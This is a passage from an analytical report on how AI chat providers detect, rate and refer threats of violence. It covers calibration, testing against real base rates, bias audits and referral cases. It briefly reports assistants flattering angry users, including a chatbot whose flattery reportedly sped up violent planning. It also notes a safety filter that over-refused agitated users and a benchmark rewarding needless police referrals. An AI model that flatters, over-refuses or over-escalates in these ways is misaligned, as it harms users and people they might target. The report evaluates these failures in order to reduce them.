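The model should estimate how likely an attack is and how soon it might happen, and a written policy should determine the response. The threshold for each response depends on three things that can change and are not facts about the user: the law, the harm a false alarm does, and what police do with reports.

OpenAI loosened its referral rule after June 2025. If it had trained a model to answer "refer" or "don't refer" under the old rule, many of the labels would now be wrong and it would have to retrain the model. If the model instead estimated the probability of harm, OpenAI could change the threshold in its policy and rerun old cases to see how many more people it would report. A reviewer could also check more easily whether a mistake came from the estimate or the threshold.

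Some mental health systems already separate risk detection from replying. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a chatbot with an independent classifier that reads only the user's messages and can show a crisis banner regardless of the chatbot's replies. The banner sometimes appears while the chatbot is calmly discussing something long past, but this is a minor drawback for a check that the chatbot's replies can't influence. In the system built by Areias and colleagues, a small classifier looks for risk, and a larger model rules out metaphors and academic discussion before the chatbot receives instructions for replying. A provider could rewrite those instructions without retraining anything. But the classifier outputs a category, such as harm to others, and a provider that wants several thresholds needs a probability.

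The same separation is useful for what a system remembers between chats. OpenAI now has a model write short factual "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. If a summary records that a user said he bought a rifle on 3 May, ChatGPT can reconsider that fact when he mentions a hunting trip, which it couldn't do if the summary said only that he is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors that will affect later chats.

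### How language models do as risk raters

Language models are better than older software at spotting threatening text. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three small open models on such texts, and the models outperformed older methods such as counting words. Judging how serious a threat is, and expressing that judgement as a number, is harder.

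Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten invented case reports to three experienced criminologists and to the 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. On a five-point scale of violence risk, the models averaged 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. The models also cited past violence far more often. In one case, a criminologist stressed six months of better impulse control, while Claude focused on the history of violence. Because the cases were invented, nobody can check whose judgements were right. The study is also small, and some of its percentages are impossible. For example, it reports that 15 per cent of the criminologists' 30 ratings were "low", which would be 4.5 ratings.

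The three models agreed with one another more than the criminologists did, at 0.79 against 0.56. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found something similar when four experts and several models sorted 206 messages into types of crisis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of experts averaged 0.55, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.65 with the experts and 0.94 with itself on repeated runs. This consistency is useful, but a model can also repeat the same mistake from run to run. In *K-Bench* (2026), an automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on the severity of domestic violence 82 per cent of the time. Individual clinicians matched each other 81 per cent of the time, but the judge had the easier comparison, because individual quirks cancel out in a consensus.

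Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, then had them score 189 interviews for depression. The choice of model explained 30 per cent of the variation in scores, while lasting differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5 per cent. Calibration removed much of the difference between raters, but raters that flagged the same number of people still disagreed about roughly one person in five. If ratings of threats vary in the same way, a provider that replaces its model will need to recalibrate before applying the old threshold, and whether some users' threats are escalated will still depend on which model it chose.

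Models seem to rank cases better than they place them on a scale. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) had six models rate posts on a seven-point scale, and most errors were between neighbouring levels. Such errors are tolerable when deciding whom a reviewer should read first, but less so when the next level up means a call to the police.

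Scores for violence may be especially unreliable. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model score from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted a description, and for violent thoughts they accepted only a 9 or a 10. People who read the 133 accepted messages confirmed 62 per cent of them, compared with 85 per cent for suicidal thoughts. Treating a 9 as a 90 per cent chance that a message expressed violent thoughts would have greatly overstated it, and whether the user would act on those thoughts is a separate question.

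### What preference training does to confidence

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through preference training, which teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that raw models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that preference training worsens their calibration even when it makes them more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that the model concentrates on the answer people prefer and neglects others that might be right.

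Training on questions with checkable answers can have the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

Assistants are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer. An assistant that has just told a user "I can tell you don't mean it" may therefore be too sure of that when it rates the threat, so a separate model should do the rating.

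Developers can improve a model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes teaching a model a realistic range of confidence before rewarding it for accuracy, which helped across 16 benchmarks. *REHEARSE* (2025) needs no retraining, because the model practises stating its confidence in a scored game and then uses that experience in later answers. But the evidence comes mostly from questions with known answers, where confidence means the chance that the model's answer is right. Estimating the chance that a user will attack someone is a different task, and to practise it a model would need data on outcomes, which providers lack.

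### Three failures to expect

A model may learn to react to violent words. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) compared 14 real threatening texts and found more hostility in those whose writers did not go on to commit violence. Fourteen texts are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits O'Toole's view that emotion is a poor guide. A model trained on the chats of a few notorious attackers can also pick up equally useless clues, such as the name of a game one of them played. Matched pairs are the main defence, because both examples in a pair contain the same violent words and the model can't use those words to tell them apart.

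Human raters may become more alarmed after a publicised attack. In the weeks after Tumbler Ridge, an expert reading about a school corridor would have found it hard not to think of the attack there, and the ratings of a model trained on that expert's judgements would have reflected the alarm long after it faded. The provider should date every rating and regularly slip in old cases that the same people have already rated. If those cases now get higher ratings, the change is in the raters rather than the users. This check could help show how much of the rise in OpenAI's referrals came from the new rule and how much from more nervous reviewers.

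Training on user approval can also teach an assistant to soothe or flatter an angry user, who is likely to approve of an assistant that takes his side and dislike one that asks whether he has a gun. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* links preference training to models that adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Professionals told Mother Jones about cases in which a chatbot's flattering encouragement had sped up a user's violent planning before others intervened. Complaints also discourage escalation, because people protest when a provider bans them by mistake, but a user whose real threat the provider missed has no reason to complain.

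Developers should therefore exclude users' ratings of conversations that contain threats from preference training, and instead use replies that experts wrote or chose. OpenAI has had clinicians write ideal replies for mental health conversations, and its 2026 training on harm to others drew on forensic psychologists. In long conversations, that work increased safe replies by 16 per cent for harm to others, compared with 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the gains don't show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely to threats.

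## Testing the system against real base rates

Developers usually test a threat detector on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless chats, because a random sample of real chats would contain almost no threats. A balanced test can measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for the kinds of chat it includes. But a provider can learn almost nothing about real use from the test's precision, the share of flags that are right.

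### How a balanced test misleads

Suppose a test set has 500 threats and 500 harmless chats. A system with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags 450 of the threats and five of the harmless chats, so its precision is 98.9 per cent. Now suppose one real chat in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of ten million chats, the same system flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision falls to about 0.09 per cent.

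A tester can correct for this by giving each kind of chat in the test set a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share of this kind in real use}}{\text{share of this kind in the test set}}$$

$$\text{precision in real use} = \frac{\text{total weight of flagged dangerous chats}}{\text{total weight of all flagged chats}}$$

In the example, each dangerous chat has a weight of 0.00001 divided by 0.5, or 0.00002, and each harmless chat has a weight of about 2. The 450 flagged threats weigh 0.009 in total and the five false alarms weigh about 10, so real threats again make up 0.09 per cent of the flagged total.

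Testers can also weight each kind of harmless chat by its share of real use. Suppose crime fiction makes up half the harmless chats in the test but only 0.1 per cent of those in real use, and the system flags 10 per cent of the fiction and no other harmless chats. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent before reweighting and 0.01 per cent after.

Reweighting can't make up for harmless cases that are too easy. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by their employer, Verily, on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 harmless ones. The filter wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the harmless messages, which were about matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. It wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless messages in a second set, drawn from mental health messages. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged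 one of the 900 harmless messages in the first set and 40 of 397 in the second.

Nelson and colleagues also projected precision at lower base rates. If one message in 200 is a crisis, the Verily filter's precision is 38 per cent using the figures from the first set and 3 per cent using those from the second. Serious threats to others are probably much rarer. For the category "violence towards others", the filter had a sensitivity of 99.2 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. With those figures, its precision would be about 0.2 per cent if one message in 100,000 were dangerous.

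### How much data a claim needs

If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless chats is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about *e*<sup>−*fn*</sup>. The chance falls to 5 per cent when *fn* is about 3. A tester who sees no false alarms can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

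To show that a system's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless chats with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the tester needs about 474,000. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, only 47 per cent of the chats flagged in the example would be dangerous, because the system would catch 0.9 dangerous chats for every false alarm.

In the crime fiction example, if the system flagged none of 500 ordinary chats, its true false-alarm rate for such chats could still be 0.6 per cent. At that rate, ordinary chats would produce about 60 times as many false alarms as crime fiction.

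Reviewers can read only the chats the system flags, rather than all 300,000, because nearly every chat in a random sample from real use is harmless. The sample should include many users, since one novelist's chats are likely to trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

### Why misses are harder to count

A balanced test with 500 threats measures how well the system catches threats that its developers thought of. To learn what it misses in real use, someone has to read chats it did not flag. In the example, ten of the 9.9 million unflagged chats are dangerous, so reviewers would have to read about 990,000 on average to find one.

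A small sample can be enough to reveal missed cases when the problem is common. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looked for abusive messages in real chat logs. A check of 29 messages that neither of its detectors had flagged found four that were abusive, which showed that the detectors were missing a lot.

*Beyond Simulations*, Slingshot AI's audit of its own chatbot, Ash, shows how little a random sample can prove about rare risks. Clinicians read 600 random chats without seeing the automated results and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. An automated judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 per cent. Ash had also offered crisis resources in all six. *Beyond Simulations* concludes by the rule of three that at most 0.5 per cent of all chats involved such a risk and got no resources.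 But only 1 per cent of the sampled chats involved such a risk, so this limit would allow for half of such chats getting no resources. If one chat in 100,000 contained a serious threat to harm others, a sample of 600 would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including even one.

Reviewers can find more misses by reading chats that scored just below the threshold, but most of the uncertainty remains. Suppose 100,000 chats scored just below the threshold and 9.8 million scored far below it. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find two dangerous chats in the first and none in the second. Each chat they read in the first group represents 100, so the system missed about 200 there. The second group could still contain as many as 29,400 dangerous chats.

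After a serious attack, the provider can also check whether the attacker had an account, what they disclosed and what the system did. OpenAI found Livelsberger's chats and Van Rootselaar's second account this way. But collecting 20 cases in which attackers had disclosed their plans might take years, and if the system had flagged 18 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. The method also makes a good system look worse than it is, because it leaves out anyone whom a referral stopped.

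### A test plan in six stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard harmless cases | Which harmless chats fool the system | How often such chats occur |
| 2. Multi-turn cases | Whether it notices danger that builds up, and danger that passes | How real users would react to its replies |
| 3. Silent trial | The number of flags in real use, and how many look justified to experts | What happens when the system acts on them |
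| 4. Random review of unflagged chats | Common kinds of miss | Sensitivity to rare threats |
| 5. Follow-up of referrals with police | What police found, and how often | What would have happened without the referral |
| 6. Repeat tests after each model change | Whether the system has got worse | Whether the old system was good enough |

The hard cases should include novelists, people who are venting, parents with intrusive thoughts and frightened relatives. Each should have a dangerous counterpart, or a system could pass by never flagging anything. In the protocol that Areias and colleagues wrote for verifying risk, an ambiguous statement calls for a clarifying question before any escalation, and an old disclosure is not enough by itself to confirm or dismiss a present risk. The test should therefore score whether the system carries on, asks a question or escalates, and should count asking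 as correct when a threat is ambiguous. A provider should not publish the error rate from this stage as if it described ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own mental health tests, which deliberately use examples that are likely to go wrong.

The multi-turn stage should include some conversations that become dangerous slowly, as in DelusionEval and the study of scattered hints by Peart and colleagues, and others that start with a threat and calm down. Testers should set a latest acceptable point for noticing the danger instead of requiring the system to notice it at an exact message. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated the safety of each reply in a conversation, and their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.64 when they judged the final reply against specific criteria.

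In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 52 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant. To check for harm to ordinary chats, OpenAI compared replies written with and without the new safety context, and reports that users had no meaningful preference. This is a reasonable test of the replies, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because users can't object to a flag they never see.

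A silent trial runs the new system on real chats while the old one remains in use. The new system's flags trigger no ban, pause or referral, but reviewers still have to read a sample of them. With the figures used above, ten million chats would produce about 100,000 flags. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these at random would expect to find about one dangerous chat, which is enough to show that precision is far below 1 per cent. If they found a plan to shoot someone that evening, they would have to act on it under the existing rule, even though this would disturb the trial.

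The provider should repeat the whole sequence when it changes the chatbot, not just the classifier, because users will give different answers to a chatbot that asks better questions. It should also run the old and new systems on the same chats. In the Ash audit, flagged chats in a batch of 10,000 fell from 576 in September 2025 to 224 in December. Most of that drop came from a stricter flagging rule, which Slingshot adopted because its clinicians could not keep up. Under the stricter rule, the September figure would have been 258.

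### When an arrest counts as a correct referral

A referral should count as confirmed only if police find evidence of danger outside the chat, such as a weapon bought for the purpose, surveillance of the target or earlier threats sent to them. An arrest alone isn't enough, because police sometimes base it only on the chat, and treating it as proof that the referral was correct would then be circular.

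Darren Zhou's case meets this standard because he had been sending his former girlfriend threatening texts. The Brazilian farmer's case remains open until investigators establish whether he approached a hired killer. Police arrested the Florida woman who threatened the sheriff's office, and prosecutors charged her, but no public information confirms her referral.

A referral that doesn't lead to an arrest isn't necessarily a false alarm, because officers may have persuaded a father to lock up his guns. The provider should therefore sort referrals into confirmed, unconfirmed, cleared and unknown, using definitions it wrote beforehand. It should check again after a year, because police may close a case within a week and the user may attack someone later. People outside the referral team should do the sorting, since the team has an interest in the result.

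Whether the provider was right to make a referral depends on what it knew at the time. The provider can test the calibration of its ratings by checking whether about 5 per cent of users rated at 5 per cent risk prove dangerous. Police visits that prevent attacks will lower the observed share, so the provider should compare its ratings with confirmed cases as well as attacks.

### What existing benchmarks cover

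Scale AI's DistressBench is among the most careful of the recent tests, but it covers only suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and set 6,901 criteria for a good reply, such as naming the right crisis line. The best of 25 models met 88.4 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 per cent. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one of the recommended resources.

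DistressBench includes no harmless users, so a model would lose no points for offering a crisis line to everyone who mentioned a bad day. The conversations are also short. All but three of the 419 multi-turn ones have exactly three user messages, and a separate set of 20 long conversations tests only one model. Longer replies also tend to score higher, and adjusting for length moves the leading model to seventh place.

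In DistressBench, one model returned no reply in 34.2 per cent of the conversations labelled as escalating, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that its safety filter wrongly targeted agitation instead of suicide planning. A threat detector that reacts to anger instead of preparation would make the same mistake, and a benchmark that counts every refusal as a success would miss it.

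*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes threats to others, in 12 statements that therapists wrote to be unmistakably dangerous. The table compares this test with four others.

| Test | Harm to others | Harmless cases | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | None | None | Mostly one or three user messages |
| Shah and colleagues | 12 statements | None | One message |
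| Nelson and colleagues | 100 messages | 900, mostly easy | One message |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | A "violent thoughts" category | Yes, but a language model assigned the labels | One message |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Homicide scenarios | None, as every scenario gets worse | Several messages |

Only the tests by Nelson and by Arnaiz-Rodriguez could be used to count false alarms, and neither includes long conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told their automated grader to count sending a user to "appropriate authorities" as an improvement, and they did not list doing so needlessly as a fault. A model trained to score well on that test could learn to recommend contacting the police too often. None of the five tests covers a decision to ban a user or make a referral.

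Testing on a small sample can also make a detector look better validated than it is. Moore and colleagues compared their detector of users' violent thoughts with human judgements on 20 messages. It caught all eight real cases, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 63 per cent.

### What OpenAI's safety report would need to contain

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised to explain how it detects and investigates violence, and to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". That wording would allow OpenAI to publish a few well-chosen successes and no error rates. For outsiders to check the system, the report would need at least the figures below.

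| Figure | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Users and chats at each stage, from automated flag to referral | See how selective each stage is |
| Results of random reviews of flagged and unflagged chats, with sample sizes | Estimate precision, and put limits on the number of misses |
| Outcomes of referrals, including unknown ones | Work out the best and worst possible precision |
| Attacks by users whose chats contained a warning, and the stage at which the system missed them | Find the weakest stage |
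| Time from flag to review and from review to referral | Judge whether urgent cases reach police in time |
| Bans that OpenAI reversed on appeal | Find some of the false alarms |
| Dates of changes to the model, thresholds and referral rule | Avoid mistaking a change of rule for a change in users |

Unknown outcomes can make the system's precision very uncertain. Suppose OpenAI made 400 referrals in six months. Police confirmed 120, cleared 100 and never reported back on the other 180. Precision would then be somewhere between 30 and 75 per cent. If OpenAI published only the resolved cases, it could report 55 per cent, and nobody would know how uncertain that figure was.

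OpenAI could publish most of these figures without telling attackers how to avoid detection, and it could combine the figures for countries with few cases to protect the people involved.

Outsiders would still have to trust that OpenAI had counted honestly. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI describes letting four outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, assess its safeguards and monitoring systems from within. An assessor with that kind of access could draw a random sample of flagged, dismissed and unflagged chats, have threat assessment professionals judge them, and compare the results with the published figures. The assessor would have to choose the sample itself, and OpenAI should not be able to remove a case because it was embarrassing.

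## Auditing for bias and abuse

A system can have good precision overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. People may also learn to trigger it deliberately to send the police to someone. Neither problem appears in a provider's total figures, so an auditor has to look for each separately.

### Dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from toxicity classifiers, programs that score text for rude or hateful language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers called fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told them the likely dialect of each tweet. Another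 team trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

Those studies were about offensiveness, but anger is closer to danger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) analysed 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and had African American raters fluent in African American English label a sample of the tweets that used the dialect heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion-recognition program, had a false-alarm rate for anger of 25 per cent on general American English and 60 per cent on African American English. The rate also more than doubled for models based on GPT and BERT. Strong emotion is a poor guide to how serious a threat is, so a threat detector that measures anger would gain little and would repeat this error.

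Chatbots can also be too lenient when a user writes in dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 replies from two small open models asked to complete sentences about race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was worded in African American English. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and real speakers may not write like that. But if safety training depends on standard English, a model could overlook a real threat in dialect, and an audit that counts only false alarms would miss this.

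### Translation, slang and lyrics

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages. They counted how often each system flagged harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies condemning it, and how often each missed hateful statements without slurs. The table shows their results for a simple word list and for Qwen3Guard-8B, a recent language model built to screen chats.

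| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Both systems raise the fewest false alarms for Hindi speakers, but they can hardly interpret what those users write, so false alarms alone are a misleading measure of bias. Larger models did much better than a small one in nine of the languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so upgrading a model can widen the gap between languages. The harmless statements were deliberately difficult, the test covered hate speech instead of threats, and two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. Even so, a provider should not assume that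 a detector tested in English works in other languages.

Word lists are still in use. According to Constantin, investigators in the Florida case wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for "key phrases" as well as threatening content, though this may be a simplification.

People reading a translation make mistakes too. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Slang can mislead even without a translation. In 2012 American border officials refused entry to a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", meaning party there. A provider should have a fluent speaker read the original before it makes a referral.

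Violent lyrics are hard to judge fairly because readers bring expectations about the genre. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016) showed people identical violent lyrics and told some that they came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. Those told it was rap found the lyrics more offensive and took them more literally. A provider could run the same experiment on its own reviewers to check for this bias. It can't exempt all lyrics, though, because a verse may name a real rival and the street he lives on.

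### Mental illness, autism and school threat assessment

Serious mental illness accounts for only about 4 per cent of violence in the United States, according to *Mental Illness and Reduction of Gun Violence and Suicide* (Swanson et al., 2015). Autism may not raise the risk at all. In *Autism and Convictions for Violent Crimes*, Heeramun and colleagues (2017) followed almost 296,000 young people in Stockholm. Autistic people had a 39 per cent higher risk of a violent conviction than the others, but a 15 per cent lower risk once the researchers allowed for attention deficit and conduct disorders.

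Software has rated sentences as more toxic merely because they mention mental illness. Hutchinson and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, reported that a widely used toxicity classifier scored "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62 out of 1, and "I am a tall person" at 0.03. A threat detector could make similar mistakes about autistic users. A deep interest in guns or past attacks can look like fixation, and someone who takes questions literally may answer "Do you have a gun?" with "Yes, two" and add no reassurance.

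School threat assessments offer evidence about how trained people handle threats. Swetlitz reported for Searchlight New Mexico in 2019 that in Albuquerque, New Mexico, students in special education made up 18 per cent of enrolment but 56 per cent of threat assessments, and Black students made up 2.6 per cent of enrolment but 9.6 per cent of assessments. By these figures, a student in special education was nearly six times as likely as other students to have an assessment, and a Black student about four times as likely as students who were not Black. The figures don't show how many assessments were mistakes.

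In *Racial/Ethnic Parity in Disciplinary Consequences Using Student Threat Assessment* (2018), Cornell and colleagues examined 1,836 students whom threat assessment teams in Virginia's schools had assessed. They found no significant differences between Black, Hispanic and white students in suspensions, school transfers or legal action. The strongest predictors of these outcomes were whether the student had a weapon and whether the team had called the threat serious. But the study included only students who had already been reported, so it can't rule out bias in who was reported. Similarly, an AI provider's investigators could be fair even if the classifier that refers users to them is biased.

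### Three measures and why they conflict

An auditor can compare false-alarm rates or precision across groups. An auditor can also give the system pairs of messages that differ only in dialect or the writer's identity and see whether the result changes.

Equal precision and equal false-alarm rates both sound like fairness, but in general a system can't have both. Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *v* the precision. The system correctly flags a share *ps* of the group. For every *v* people it flags correctly, it flags 1 − *v* by mistake, so the mistaken flags are *ps*(1 − *v*)/*v* of the group. Dividing by the harmless share, 1 − *p*, gives

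$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times s$$

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the system flags nobody by mistake. In this invented example, precision is 50 per cent and sensitivity 80 per cent in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous users | 1,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
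| Dangerous users flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Harmless users flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A harmless member of group B is twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group A, because of what other members of group B do. If the provider improves the system for group B until its false-alarm rate also falls to 0.8 per cent, with the same sensitivity, precision for group B rises to 67 per cent. A flag is then stronger evidence against someone in group B than against someone in group A.

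Real base rates are far lower, but the ratio stays about the same. A provider could equalise false-alarm rates by raising the threshold for group B, but it would then miss more attackers in that group, whose victims often belong to the same group. It could instead lower the threshold for group A, but it would then report more harmless people. A better policy is to use one threshold for everyone, publish the false-alarm rates, and investigate flagged cases more thoroughly in the group with the higher rate, since new facts can clear harmless people without letting attackers through.

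All of this assumes that the provider knows the base rates, but its records of who was dangerous come largely from police. Suppose the system flags 800 dangerous and 800 harmless people in each group, but police wrongly record a quarter of the harmless people in group B as dangerous. Precision then appears to be 50 per cent for group A and 62.5 per cent for group B, so the system seems to work better for group B only because police wrongly recorded some of its members as dangerous.

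Paired messages avoid this problem because the auditor knows that nothing relevant has changed. But they can understate how often a model wrongly flags messages about one group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested how language models classify hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. In sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 mistakes about Black people involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, which have no equivalent for some other groups.

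The researchers attribute most of the raw gap to the make-up of the test. That is a fair explanation of GLM's mistakes, but someone who uses those words with friends would still be flagged more often. An auditor should report both the paired test result, which helps to find the cause, and the raw rate, which shows how many people are affected.

### Auditing without records of race or health

Providers don't usually ask users for their race or their diagnoses, and most users would not want them to. Paired tests don't need this data. Native speakers should write the test messages, and each language needs many of them. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if a system's error rate is normally 10 per cent, a tester needs about 200 cases in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rate in one language is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. With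 only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 points on average by chance alone.

An auditor studying real users can start with data the provider already has, such as language and country. Location can serve as a rough proxy for race. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* matched tweets to census areas and found that software detected more anger where more residents were African American (a correlation of 0.27). A provider could compare flag rates across areas in the same way, but a high rate in one area wouldn't show whose messages were flagged or whether the flags were wrong. Software could also guess each user's dialect from their messages as a proxy for race, but keeping a record of those guesses would itself be dangerous.

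The provider could instead survey a sample of users through an outside body. It would invite everyone whom reviewers had flagged and cleared in the past year, along with ten times as many other users, so that an invitation would not reveal that someone had been flagged. The outside body would keep the answers, match them to coded account numbers and give the provider only totals for each group. The main weakness of this approach is that people who distrust the provider, including some who suspect it has reported them, are the least likely to reply.

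There are too few referrals to detect bias quickly. OpenAI makes about 800 a year. If 40 concerned one group and half of those proved justified, the true share of justified referrals for that group could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. Auditors should therefore look for bias mainly at the human review stage, where there are many more cases, and check referrals one by one.

### Framing and false reports

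A provider knows which account sent a message, but not who typed it. A former partner may still have the password, a thief may have bought it, and families share tablets. Someone who wants to harm the account's owner can use this access to send threats that make the owner look dangerous.

Technical records only partly help identify who wrote a threat. According to *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026), South Korean police found a Claude user in December 2026 by tracing his internet address, and he admitted writing the messages. But an internet address identifies a connection, which a whole household or café may share.

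Andrew Finch's death in Wichita after a hoax call shows that a wrong address can get someone killed. Two video game players had quarrelled online, and one got the caller to send police to the other's home, but the address was out of date. Finch had no part in the dispute. A provider could make the same mistake by giving police an old billing address. Officers may also trust a report from a large company more than an anonymous call, which makes a planted threat more dangerous than a phone hoax in that respect.

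Before referring a threat to police, the provider should check whether the message came from the user's usual device and location, whether the password had recently been changed, and whether the writing resembles the user's other messages. These checks are not conclusive, since a real attacker may use a new phone and a guilty user can claim that someone stole the account. If the threat is for tonight, the provider should report it before running them and tell police that it has not confirmed who wrote the message.

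Impostors can also ask the company for user data. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who posed as police officers making emergency requests. A provider that has just made a referral will expect a call from the police, so it should call back on a number it already has before sending anything more.

### Pressure to report dissent

Once a company can search private chats for threats, a government may ask it to search for other things. Officials might start with threats to attack politicians, which often justify a referral, then ask for insults, then for plans for an illegal demonstration. Some countries already legally classify peaceful opposition as extremism, so a provider that promised to report "serious crimes" there would be committed to reporting dissidents.

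Technology companies have both resisted government surveillance and cooperated with it, sometimes informally and without full legal process, according to a legal review that Cheon and colleagues cite. In the best-known cautionary example, data that Yahoo gave Chinese authorities helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in 2005. Yahoo was responding to a demand, but a company that refers users to the authorities on its own initiative would have no demand to challenge in court.

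A rule that limits escalation to danger to life or physical safety gives staff a reason to refuse official requests to look for anything else. The provider can also require officials to submit in writing every request about what to look for. Both safeguards depend on the provider's willingness to lose business in the officials' country. Neither helps much if the state can order the provider to change the rule and keep the order secret.

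### The San Francisco case

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on The San Francisco Standard's reporting. A spokesperson told the Standard that this was the company's safeguards process "working as intended". The man said he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him.

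The referral was defensible. The user had named a real person and claimed to have a weapon, and a reviewer would have had good reason to report the same words about anyone else. People in the AI industry do face threats and attacks. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a person accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, according to Reuters. Days after the user's messages to Claude, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed.

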